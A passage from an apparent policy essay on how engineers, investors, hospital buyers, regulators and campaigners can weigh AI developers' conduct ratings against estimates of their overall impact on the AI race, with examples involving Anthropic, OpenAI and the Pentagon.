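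Weak predictions can still be useful for some decisions. A difference of six deaths per 1,000 patients is small to someone choosing between two nearby hospitals. But if better procedures caused that difference, and a health service could extend them to 500,000 patients a year, it would save about 3,000 lives a year. Similarly, a precaution might be worth requiring from every AI developer even if knowing which developers already take it barely helps predict which one will have the next accident.

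### Choosing an employer, a share or a supplier

An engineer with offers from OpenAI and Anthropic needs to know how each company behaves, in particular whether managers act on warnings from staff and whether she could criticise the company after leaving. The overall grades are too broad for this. If she is deciding whether to work for an AI developer at all, even an accurate ranking won't help. Coxon tried both companies and concluded that neither was acting responsibly.

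She also can't rely on an estimate of the company's total impact, because her own effect may be different. Even if a developer makes a catastrophe more likely, she might reduce the danger by joining its testing team if the next-best candidate would miss faults that she would catch. And she might increase the danger by making models more capable, even at a company that does more good than harm.

An investor who cares about consequences has to ask what buying shares would change. Someone who buys existing Google shares pays another shareholder, and the company gets nothing directly. Someone who buys new shares when Anthropic goes public could be paying for more computing power. An investor who only wants to avoid profiting from wrongdoing can ignore this difference, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund can when it refuses to hold tobacco shares.

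Investors who want to influence a developer also need to know who controls it. A fund that followed the Norwegian committee's preference for persuasion over exclusion would have little power at Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic, where the founders can outvote other shareholders on most matters. It could explain its concerns to the managers but couldn't force them to act.

A hospital buying a chatbot needs to know how often it makes mistakes with patients like the hospital's own. Neither a conduct rating nor an estimate of the developer's effect on the AI race measures that. The developer's conduct matters when the hospital can't check something itself, such as whether the developer will protect the hospital's records or promptly report a fault. Customers may also disagree about what conduct they want. Many people admired Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon treated the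 company's independence as a reason not to rely on it.

There is some evidence that a reputation for safety affects these choices. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days. But Anthropic was growing quickly, which made its shares attractive to engineers, and the dispute gave Claude a lot of publicity, so neither example isolates the effect of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

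Such loyalty probably has limits among software developers, since customers on the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied soon switched to newer models. Reputations for safety don't change that fast, so performance and price probably explain most of the switching.

### Regulating and campaigning

A regulator needs different evidence for different decisions. To punish one developer after an accident, it needs to know what the company knew and did, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. To compensate the victims, it mainly needs to know who caused the harm. To decide how fast the whole industry may develop AI, it needs an estimate of the combined danger from all developers.

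Conduct ratings are most misleading for that last decision. Every developer could test its models thoroughly and report the results honestly while still speeding up whenever a rival did. In Gan's model, for example, a shared speed limit cut the danger far more than devoting extra computing power to safety did.

A regulator that relied on impact alone would make a different mistake. It might conclude that Corvane does more good than harm and so excuse the company for hiding a serious accident. A hospital that saves thousands of people each year still isn't allowed to conceal a fatal error. If useful companies could break the rules without penalty, other companies would have less reason to report their accidents, and the regulator would lose the information it needs to prevent the next one.

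Each developer would also argue for the baseline that made it look best. It is much easier to establish whether a company lied to an inspector than whether the world would be better without the company.

Campaigners who want to slow the AI race have a reason to consider a developer's influence as well as its conduct. Mistral got the worst grade in July 2026, but a campaign against it might do little to slow the race. Pressuring Anthropic might achieve more because it is a leader in the race and because, as Elmore argues, its good reputation makes people reluctant to oppose the industry.

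A campaigner who thinks Anthropic does more harm than good can't infer from this that its staff are dishonest or don't care. Those accusations need evidence about conduct, such as broken promises or concealed warnings. A campaigner who wants a law that slows every developer can use the developers' ratings without settling which company is worst. For that purpose, it matters more that the highest grade was a C+ than that Anthropic received it.
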